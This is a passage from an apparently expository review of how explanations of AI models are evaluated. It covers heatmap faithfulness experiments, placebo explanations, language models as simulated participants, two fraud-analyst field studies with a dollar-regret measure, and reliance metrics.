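The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw charts of a single jagged line and predicted whether an AI would put each line in Class A or Class B. To make a line, the researchers generated 200 points of random ups and downs, then added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) across 30 of them. The random part had peaks and valleys of a similar size, so people could hardly pick out the added one without help. A heatmap over the chart showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used. There was no real AI, and the researchers set the classification rule themselves, so they knew what a correct heatmap should highlight.

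One group's heatmaps highlighted exactly the added shape. For the other groups, the researchers slid the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the shape. Even a perfect heatmap did not reveal the answer, because participants had to check whether the line underneath rose or fell. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, predicted the class of 20 more without it, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

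| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. People did clearly worse with 70% and 55% correct heatmaps than with perfect ones (p < 0.001 for both). Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the data rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This is an awkward gap because Baer and colleagues think differences of this size are plausible between real explanation methods.

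Faithfulness therefore affected understanding, but not in proportion. People shown a heatmap that was more than half right did barely better than guessing. The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it cannot show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or failed to help them.

Perfect heatmaps also helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, but only 12 of those 23 could describe the right pattern. Many of the others stayed near chance. Nobody who saw heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct got more than 15 right. Some participants in every group wrote only about the heatmap and never mentioned the line, so they may not have known how to use the explanation. A faithfulness score would not reveal this problem, since it depends only on the explanation and the model.

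### Faithfulness scores for real methods

Colin and colleagues had earlier found no such benefit from faithfulness when they compared six existing methods for highlighting the important parts of an image. Their experiments had 1,150 participants and three tasks. In one, a model told huskies from wolves largely by the background. In another, it sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot easily tell apart. In the last, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps.

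Some of the six explanation methods helped a great deal. By the last round of the husky task, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the model's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had trained without explanations. But the best method varied by task. Saliency, the simplest, was among the least useful for huskies and the most useful for leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

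Deletion scores did not predict how useful the methods were. If anything, methods with better scores were slightly less useful, and some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves had some of the best faithfulness scores. For the foxes, Colin and colleagues suspect that the heatmaps showed people where to look but not what to look for. Learning that a model uses the ears does not help much if the two animals' ears look alike.

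These results are compatible with the heatmap experiment. Colin and colleagues could only look for correlations across the six real methods, which differ in how cluttered their pictures are as well as in how faithful they are. Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlight, and they defined faithfulness as overlap instead of using a deletion test. Together, the two studies suggest that large losses of faithfulness do harm when all else is equal, but that a deletion score is a poor way to choose between methods that differ in other respects.

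### Predicting the model instead of doing the job

Both of these studies measured usefulness by forward simulation, which is itself a substitute. Few people need to predict a model's output in their work, since the computer will show it to them. Using forward simulation to measure usefulness assumes that people who can predict a model will also make better decisions with it. The apartment experiments give reason to doubt this, because showing people a small model's weights made the model easier to predict but its worst mistakes harder to correct.

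*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with a more realistic one. In both, online participants saw 24 photos of meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised, and every participant saw both kinds.

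In the prediction task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or ingredients, so this task alone would have suggested that the two kinds of explanation were equally good. In the realistic task, 65 people saw the AI's answer and its explanation, then made their own decision about the meal. The two kinds of explanation again led to similar results when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals but only 48% of the time with ingredients (p = 0.01).

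The prediction task failed to reveal a difference that would matter a lot to anyone relying on the AI. Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People can't predict an AI's decision without studying its explanation, but when they make their own decision they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. A follow-up study with eleven people supports this. They did the realistic task while thinking aloud, which made them attend to the explanations, and their preferences resembled those from the prediction task.

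The comparison is imperfect because only people in the prediction task saw the true fat content, so the two groups differed in their information as well as their task. The realistic task was also only relatively realistic, since it used online workers instead of dietitians or patients. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

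Forward simulation has a further weakness if people can see the explanation while they predict the model's output. The explanation may reveal that output, so people could score perfectly without understanding the model. Colin and colleagues avoided this by hiding the heatmaps during the test.

### Asking people what they think

Ratings are even easier to collect, but in the meal experiments they were misleading. In the realistic task, 63% of people preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more, although they caught fewer of its mistakes. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. A designer who relied on preferences would have chosen a different explanation depending on which task participants did.

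People may rate any explanation highly, even an empty one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no new information. Online participants practised chess puzzles with an AI that recommended moves. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw a useful reason, such as that the move forks the king and rook with a pawn. Everyone then solved new puzzles without help, and the researchers scored them on speed and number of moves.

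| Explanation in practice | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful reason | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, people who had seen useful reasons did significantly better than people who had seen placebos (p = 0.02), but the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the AI (p = 0.85) or in how well they thought it explained itself (p = 0.21).

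In the study by Shymanski and colleagues, satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between two kinds of explanation that had different effects on learning. This result is stronger than their claim that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied. Their data do not support that claim, because people given placebo explanations were no more satisfied than people given none. People given useful reasons also did not do significantly better on the test than people given no explanation. Only 96 people answered the survey, so the study could have missed modest differences in satisfaction.

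In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to work out which of four goals an AI was pursuing in the game *Ms. Pac-Man*. Participants were right 53% of the time when they saw video clips of the AI's behaviour in similar situations. With the other three kinds of explanation, they were right between 22.5% and 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their accuracy did not correlate with how easy they found the task or how well they thought they understood an explanation.

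In the heatmap experiment, participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then the correlation was weak to moderate. About 40% of the people shown the 70% correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although that group's accuracy was close to chance. The ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were bad, which is when designers most need to detect a problem.

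### Training an algorithm to act as the user

Some researchers replace the participant with software. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose the following procedure:

1. Choose the question that users will have to answer, and generate many examples for which the right answer is known.
2. For each example, record exactly what a participant would see, such as the applicant's details and the LIME scores.
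3. Train an algorithm to answer the question from that information alone.
4. Test it on new examples, and repeat the process for each explanation method.

The algorithm's accuracy is an estimate of how much useful information the display contains. If the algorithm can't learn to answer the question, people probably can't either, unless they know something that isn't in the display.

Chen and colleagues compared such algorithms with people on three tasks. One was forward simulation, for which the human results came from an earlier study. In another, people had to say whether the model's output would go up if one feature increased. In the last, they had to detect whether someone had filled in missing ages in the training data with the average age. For each of these two tasks, the researchers recruited 80 online workers, 20 for each kind of display. (GAM, in the table, is a type of model that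 adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can look at the curves directly. Anchors explains a prediction with an if-then rule.)

| Task | Explanation | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
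| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the filled-in ages | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Wherever the algorithm did much better with one explanation than with another, people did too. The second task shows why an explanation's content matters. In the apartment model, adding a bathroom raises the price. LIME would give a one-bathroom apartment a positive score for bathrooms, but SHAP would give it a negative score because it has fewer bathrooms than average. A user who read the SHAP score as advice about what to change would wrongly conclude that adding a bathroom would lower the price.

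Small differences in the algorithm's results did not carry over to people. In the second task, the algorithm did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation, but people's averages were in the opposite order. The algorithm's accuracy also does not predict how well people will do. It had up to 1,000 training examples for the first two tasks, whereas the online workers had 15, and it does not get bored or cling to a first impression. It would be unlikely to reproduce the meal result if that came from people skipping the explanation to save effort.

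LIME's perfect score in the first task is somewhat suspect. LIME calculates its feature scores from the model's output for the case in question, so the algorithm may have learned to infer the output from those scores. That would be the leak Colin and colleagues warned about, and the perfect score would then be little evidence of whether LIME helps people understand the model.

The method can also help researchers design a study. In the last task, the algorithm did much worse when it was given only ten people's records at a time instead of 1,000. Chen and colleagues therefore showed their participants charts that summarised 1,000 records. Without the simulation, they might have shown participants too few records and wrongly concluded that the explanations were useless.

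### Language models as participants

Unlike a trained algorithm, which has to learn each task from scratch, a large language model can read the same instructions as a human participant, so researchers have begun to use language models as simulated participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) was an early attempt to repeat a study of explanations this way. *ConSim* (2025) used language models as an approximation of people, not a replacement for them, to run forward simulation on a scale that would be impractical with human participants.

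In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, the broadest test so far, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published studies into prompts and gave them to 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They expected the models to rank the explanations in the same order as people did, but not to match people's scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, averaged 0.65.

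Kenny and colleagues also worked out when a language model should rank two explanations in the same order as people's scores do. The model can be wrong about how well people do with each explanation and still get the order right, as long as its two errors differ by less than the gap between people's average scores. In one of the five studies, which taught people about blood alcohol, people averaged 63.6% after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. If a language model scored 10 points too high on the first and 13 points too high on the second, its errors would differ by 3 points, and its scores of 73.6% and 74.4% would put the causal explanations ahead. Language models should therefore rank explanations more reliably when people's scores are further apart.

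The hardest case was a study in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model. The professionals did best with a display that combined information about the data and the model. Twelve of the 14 language models correlated positively with the human order, but the researchers could rule out a correlation of zero or below for only five. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did well on the other studies, each had a correlation of −0.5. This result is discouraging because professionals are the participants researchers would most like to replace.

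The average correlation of 0.65 is also less impressive than it looks. Three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and half of all possible orderings of three things correlate positively with the right one. A fourth study was about plans for getting a loan after a refusal. People had been less willing to carry out plans that required bigger changes, and the correlation measures whether the language models were too. It does not compare the models' responses with people's. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to shortlist explanations before testing them on people.

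Wang and Hu (2026) set a stricter standard in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* They repeated a human study with language models in place of the participants, who had seen the start of an AI's answer and chosen whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The original study reported how often people relied on the AI for five subject areas and three levels of certainty in its wording. The closest model's rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subject areas were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6 points.

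Another model in that study had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people but was wrong about the rates by 30.9 points. A model can therefore rank well and still make large errors in estimating how much people rely on an AI. All the models were small or old by 2026 standards, and newer ones might do better.

Language models may also be poor stand-ins for particular groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found the simulated users unreliable for testing AI agents. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists a study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson that compared language models with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups and warned that the models can misportray these groups and flatten the differences within them. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing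 style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found hints of bias and a lack of depth in GPT-4o's answers in a writing task with 30 people. These studies did not test explanations of models, but they raise a similar doubt about testing loan explanations on simulated applicants, since a language model has no file of its own in which to notice an old debt.

### Choosing a substitute

A researcher can use a substitute for real users to reject some explanations early, as long as a bad result counts against the explanation. A good result is only a reason to test the explanation with real users.

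| Substitute | What a bad result can rule out | What a good result cannot establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap with a known answer | That the explanation points to what the model uses, if the model does use the planted feature | That people can work out the model's rule from it |
| Deletion score | Little on its own, because the result depends on how the test removes information | That the explanation is more useful than one with a lower score |
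| Forward simulation | That these people can anticipate the model with this explanation | That they will notice its mistakes or decide better |
| Ratings | That people find the explanation clear or want to use it | That they have understood it or will do better with it |
| Trained algorithm | That the display alone contains enough information for the task | That people will find and use the information |
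| Language model | Nothing with confidence yet | How people will behave, especially professionals or particular groups |

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends checking that explanations are faithful to the model before recruiting anyone, because a study of unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect. A bank that wants to help its loan officers spot unreliable scores could start by planting a known fault in a model and dropping any explanation that fails to point to it. It could then train an algorithm to spot unreliable scores from what the officers would see, and drop any display from which the algorithm learns nothing. Language models could help find confusing instructions. If several explanations remain, the bank should test them with loan officers rather than pick the one with the best deletion score, which could be one of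 the least useful, as it was in the husky and leaf tasks.

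## Testing explanations in the real job: two studies of fraud analysts

Researchers seldom test explanations on people doing their actual jobs, and they repeat such tests even more rarely. They did both at a large online retailer, where three professional analysts took part in two studies of the same explanation methods. The second study changed the mix of orders, the choices open to the analysts and the scoring method, and it reached some different conclusions.

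### How the retailer reviews orders

The retailer uses a random forest, a model that averages the answers of many decision trees, to give each order a fraud risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves orders that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, plus a few that the retailer's own rules flag. They can see the addresses, the items, details of the customer's device, and the history of the card or account.

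The analysts therefore mostly see orders for which the model's prediction is uncertain. The score is less informative for these orders than for orders in general, which also limits how much an explanation of the score can help the analysts.

### The first study

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts 1,300 past orders from this uncertain range, selected so that about half were fraudulent. The analysts could only accept or decline each one. In the first stage they saw only the order's data, in the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third they also saw an explanation of the score.

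Each explanation listed the six input features, out of 111, that contributed most to the score. Red marked features that made the order look more suspicious, and green marked features that made it look less so. LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter calculated the contributions. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and records how much each feature changes the prediction. The researchers gave all three types of explanation the same layout so that only their content would differ. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their features for the same order.

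| Information shown | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

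Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so the analysts did barely better than chance with the score alone. The score made them about a quarter faster (p < 0.01) but less accurate (p = 0.08, significant at the 10% threshold the researchers had set). With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone, but none of these gains was significant. The researchers had chosen the number of orders to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 8 points. Adding explanations did not significantly change decision times either, but the analysts were significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME (p < 0.01) or SHAP (p = 0.09).

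Showing the score may also have reduced accuracy by less than the published 11 points. The published percentages fit a data-only batch in which 46% of the orders were fraudulent and a score batch in which 53% were. Because the analysts accepted most orders, a batch with less fraud was easier to get right. If half of each batch had been fraudulent, the same rates of catching fraud and declining legitimate orders would give accuracies of about 60% with data only and 53% with the score, a gap of 7 points.

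### What the second study changed

In the published version of their study, Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that the first experiment differed from the analysts' job in two ways. The mix of orders was artificial, since only about 15% of the orders analysts review are fraudulent. The main measure was accuracy, which treats every order and every kind of mistake as equally important to the retailer.

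The researchers kept the real fraud rate and gave the analysts 500 new orders in each condition. The analysts could now also escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers assumed this colleague would always be right but would take an extra 600 seconds.

Two new conditions served as placebos. One gave analysts explanations that listed randomly chosen features, and the other listed details irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. If the analysts did as well with these as with SHAP, any benefit of SHAP could not come from what it reveals about the model.

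### Scoring decisions by the money lost

The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what the retailer would earn if every decision were right. Approving a legitimate order worth *v* dollars earns (1 + λ)*v*, where λ is the customer's expected future value as a multiple of this order. If an analyst declines the order, the customer may pay another way, so the retailer loses the sale only with probability β and the customer's future business only with probability δ. The expected loss is (β + δλ)*v*. Approving a fraudulent order loses α*v*, which covers the refund, the goods, the card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Declining a fraudulent order earns and loses nothing. Added up over all orders, this gives

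PDR = [ (β + δλ) · D + α · F ] / [ (1 + λ) · L ]

where D is the total value of the legitimate orders that the analyst declined, F is the total value of the frauds that the analyst approved, and L is the total value of all legitimate orders.

Suppose there are four orders, two legitimate and two fraudulent, with one of each worth $50 and the other $500. Let λ be 1, β 0.5, δ 0.1 and α 1.5. Perfect decisions would earn 2 × $550 = $1,100. Two analysts each make one mistake, so both are 75% accurate. The first declines the $50 legitimate order, which loses 0.6 × $50 = $30, a regret of 2.7%. The second approves the $500 fraudulent order, which loses 1.5 × $500 = $750, a regret of 68%.

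For the experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues set λ to 3, β to 0.5 and δ to 0.1, based on the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts. They print α as −3, the payoff from approving a fraud, but it has to be +3 in the formula for losses. Declining a legitimate order then loses 0.8 times its value, and approving a fraud loses 3 times its value. Leaving escalation aside, an analyst should decline any order with more than a 21% chance of being fraudulent (0.8 / 3.8) to minimize losses, but only those above 50% to maximize accuracy.

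In Guo and colleagues' terms, percent dollar regret is the payoff in a decision task. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated their analysis with other parameter values and report that the findings held.

### What the second study found

| Information shown | Percent dollar regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate orders declined | Orders escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
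| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
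| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

(Analysts saw the order's data in every condition.)

The score raised accuracy by almost 6 points (p = 0.03) but did not appreciably reduce the money lost. With the score, the analysts declined fewer legitimate orders but caught about the same share of frauds, and missing a fraud costs more than declining a legitimate order. Accuracy is an especially poor guide when fraud is this rare. An analyst who approved every order would be about 85% accurate, better than the analysts were in any condition. If frauds and legitimate orders had the same average value, that analyst's regret would be about 13%, worse than the analysts' regret in any condition.

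The analysts were also 28 seconds faster with the score (p = 0.0001), but much of this depends on how much time each escalation is assumed to add. If each one adds the full 600 seconds, the fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

None of the three explanation methods significantly changed regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. Decisions took about 16 seconds longer with SHAP (p = 0.01) and about 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). The placebo explanations led to similar regret and accuracy, and the irrelevant details slowed the analysts by about as much as the real explanations did.

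The analysts could tell the placebos from the real explanations. They rated their information as much worse with the placebos, even compared with no explanation, although the data and score were the same. They felt sure about more of their decisions with the real explanations than with the score alone, by more than 10 percentage points. So the professionals' ratings, like those of the online participants in earlier experiments, did not track how well they performed.

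In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features compared with their past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the most relevant data stood out. Both requests were for help finding and judging evidence about the order, which a list of contributions to the score helps with only indirectly.

### Where the two papers differ

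Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion "drastically different" from that of the first study, by Jesus and colleagues, which they say attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations. The first study's tests do not support this description. Jesus and colleagues report in their results that no explanation produced a significant difference in accuracy compared with the score alone. The only significant difference in accuracy was that analysts did better with data alone than with data and the score. The confusion may come from the abstract, which says that all the explanation methods improved accuracy over the score but does not mention that the improvements were not significant. Four of the first paper's authors also co-wrote the second.

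Neither study provides good evidence that these explanations helped the analysts make better decisions. The score lowered accuracy in the first study but raised it in the second. Explanations slowed the analysts significantly only in the second study, where escalations added to the average time.

The case for realistic experiments doesn't depend on the misdescription. If the second study had measured only accuracy, its results would have suggested that the score improved the analysts' decisions, even though the retailer lost about as much money as before. But the studies are weak evidence that a more realistic design reverses conclusions about explanations, because the first study found no significant gain to reverse.

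### Four requirements for a realistic test

Amarasinghe and colleagues say that a study of whether explanations are useful in a real application needs four things:

1. The real task, with a measure that reflects what the organisation is trying to achieve.
2. Real data from that setting, with its complications left in.
3. Real users who do the task in their work.
4. Sound inference, which includes the right comparison conditions, enough cases, and an analysis that accounts for uncertainty.

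The first fraud study had real users and real orders, but it fell short on the first requirement because it ignored the value of orders, and on the second because it changed the share of fraudulent orders. The study of anaesthetists mentioned in the discussion of costs fell short on the fourth.

That study, *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017), tested a system that estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will drop to 92% or below. The system shows the risk and the factors that raise or lower it, such as a high body mass index or shallow breaths. Five practising anaesthetists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk themselves, with the system's help for about half of the cases. The researchers scored them on how well they ranked the cases by risk. A score of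 1 means that every case that ended in low oxygen got a higher risk estimate than every case that did not, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with the system | System alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low oxygen at any time, estimated before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Low oxygen in the next five minutes, estimated during it | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

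The system clearly helped (p < 0.0001 for both tasks), but doctors never saw the risk without the reasons. A doctor who ignored the reasons and copied the number would have scored 0.83 on the first task, so the prediction alone could account for the whole improvement. Doctors did worse than the system because, when they departed from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have encouraged them to trust the number or given them reasons to depart from it, and only a condition with the risk alone could separate these effects.

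The same gap would have made the explanations in the first fraud study look useful. All three groups with explanations decided faster than the data-only group, but so did the group with only the score.

Explanations have since become common in this field. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found that SHAP is now the dominant method, but that there is no standard framework for evaluating explanations and hospitals have largely not adopted the models.

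### What three analysts can and cannot show

The second fraud study came closest to the analysts' real work, but it had only three participants. The researchers could not give different people different conditions, so they randomly assigned orders rather than analysts to conditions. This makes it unlikely that one condition got much easier orders. The effects of the score, SHAP and TreeInterpreter on speed remained in a statistical model that adjusted for the analyst and the value of the order. The three participants were all the analysts available for this deployment, so the retailer learned something about the people who would use the explanations.

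Another company would learn much less from the study because only three analysts took part. Five hundred orders per condition give a fair picture of how those three behave, but little evidence of how much other analysts would differ from them. Adjusting for the analyst removes the average differences among the three but doesn't help predict how a fourth would behave. The study also can't show whether explanations help new analysts more than experienced ones.

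The order of the conditions is another problem, and adding analysts would help only if different people saw the conditions in different orders. All three analysts worked first with the data alone, then with the score, and then with the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the two placebos. Part of the speed-up from the score may therefore be practice, and part of the slowdown from SHAP may come from seeing an explanation for the first time in the experiment. The researchers suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the placebos. The analysts approved 72% of orders in the data-only stage and about 86% in the last two conditions. If they became more lenient over time, that would also help explain why they caught fewer frauds with every kind of explanation, including the placebos, than with the score alone.

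The lack of a significant difference is also only weak evidence that the explanations had no effect. At a fraud rate of 15%, each condition had only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught about 37 with the score and 29 with LIME, a gap that could easily arise by chance but would be expensive if it were real. Regret is even noisier, because one costly fraud can outweigh many small orders. The study therefore gives no reason to think these explanations helped, but it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

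Neither team estimated the ceiling on performance, a step Guo and colleagues recommend. If the ceiling is low for these uncertain orders, collecting more data about each order would help the retailer more than looking for a better explanation.

### Later studies with professionals

Among later experiments, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to meeting the four requirements, and its result was positive. The study tested heatmaps at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Workers looked at images of 200 circuit boards and approved or rejected each one, with about ten seconds per image, on an interface modelled on the one they use at work. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to see either a quality score from an AI or the same score with a heatmap of suspected defects. Both groups saw the score, so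 the comparison isolates the heatmap's effect.

Workers with heatmaps performed 7.7 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). The 9,600 judgements in the analysis correspond to 48 workers, many more than in either fraud study. Assigning workers rather than images to conditions also avoids the problem of a fixed order. In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, and heatmaps improved their performance by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3).

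The researchers excluded people who failed the tutorial, ran out of time or performed far below their group's average. They had registered these rules in advance, but the remaining groups could still differ if heatmaps affected who finished. Defects appeared in 14% of the circuit board images, which is probably more than on a working production line.

The results may differ from those of the fraud studies because a heatmap shows a worker where to look on the circuit board, and the worker can then see whether a component is missing. A fraud analyst who reads that the time since the last purchase raised the score still has to decide whether that is a good reason for suspicion. The factory AI also detected 92.9% of defects by itself, so workers could have improved just by following it more often. The fraud analysts saw only orders on which their model was unsure.

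The 2022 field experiment by DeStefano and colleagues at a fashion company also took place in real work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations because it compared an interpretable model with a different, uninterpretable one. Any difference in results could come from the models' different recommendations. The apartment-price experiments avoided this problem by matching their models' predictions.

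Two medical studies from 2025 included the comparison that was missing from the anaesthesia study. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 76 dermatologists could tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's prediction and 82.7% when the AI also described and marked the visual signs behind it (p = 0.013). Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so on average they got less than half an image more right. They always saw the explanations in a second round with the same images, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images twice. Half of the images showed melanomas, far more than in a clinic, and the dermatologists had no information about the patients.

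In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's prediction, and 14.3 days when they also saw similar images from the model's training data. The last improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The clinicians were real users of ultrasound, but they are not trained to estimate fetal age by eye, so the task did not meet the first requirement.

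Clinicians varied widely around the averages, and some did worse with explanations than without them. Age, experience and attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit. If Nicolson and colleagues had tested only three of the ten, they could have found a clear benefit or a clear harm depending on whom they picked. This is a good reason to be cautious about the fraud studies. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between their ratings and the change in their error). Ratings were a useful guide to who had benefited here, unlike in the second fraud study, but ten people are too few to settle the matter.

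In real work, analysts can also check a prediction in ways other than reading an explanation. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports that analysts who look for crimes with a common offender often checked the AI's suggestions by comparing the offenders' behaviour themselves, using traditional methods. An experiment that prevented them from doing this might make explanations seem more useful than they are on the job.

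Studies like these take so much of professionals' time that it makes sense to reuse their results. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating automated scores as hypotheses about a particular task. A company would first measure how well its own staff perform with several explanations, then check which automated scores rank the explanations in the same order. It could use those scores to screen new explanations for the same task, though it would still need some tests with people. To choose scores this way, the company needs some explanations that help and some that don't. The fraud studies offer little basis for such a check because neither found a significant difference in decision quality between the three explanation methods, and TreeInterpreter's speed advantage in the first study did not recur in the second.

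## Measuring whether users rely on a model when they should

Most people who use a model at work need to know, for each prediction, whether to follow it. Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The accuracy of users' decisions is a poor measure of this on its own, because people who use a good model can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often, even if they get no better at noticing its mistakes.

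### Switching and holding

The usual method is to ask people for their own answer, show them the model's answer, and let them change their minds. Researchers then look at the cases in which either the person or the model was right at the start, but not both. The switch rate is how often people adopt the model's answer when they were wrong and the model was right. The hold rate is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong. (The research literature calls these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.)

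Suppose a bank tests its loan officers on past applications. In 40 cases the officers start out wrong and the model is right, and in 20 cases the officers start out right and the model is wrong.

| | Switch rate | Hold rate | Right by switching (of 40) | Right by holding (of 20) | Total right (of 60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without an explanation | 70% | 40% | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| With an explanation | 80% | 20% | 32 | 4 | 36 |
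| Always following the model | 100% | 0% | 40 | 0 | 40 |

With the explanation, the officers lost what ability they had to tell good predictions from bad ones, but a study that measured only accuracy would have found no effect. Without the explanation, they followed the model in 70% of the cases where it was right and 60% of those where it was wrong. With it, they followed the model in 80% of both. If the bank used a weaker model, the explanation would also reduce accuracy. For example, if the model were right in 20 of the 60 cases and the officers in the other 40, the same rates would give 30 correct decisions without the explanation and 24 with it.

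An officer with a low hold rate may still be showing good judgement, since following the model every time would get 40 cases right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the model turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible policy. The switch and hold rates are graded by outcome, and are easier to interpret if researchers also report how many cases of each kind there were and how well people would have done by always following the model.

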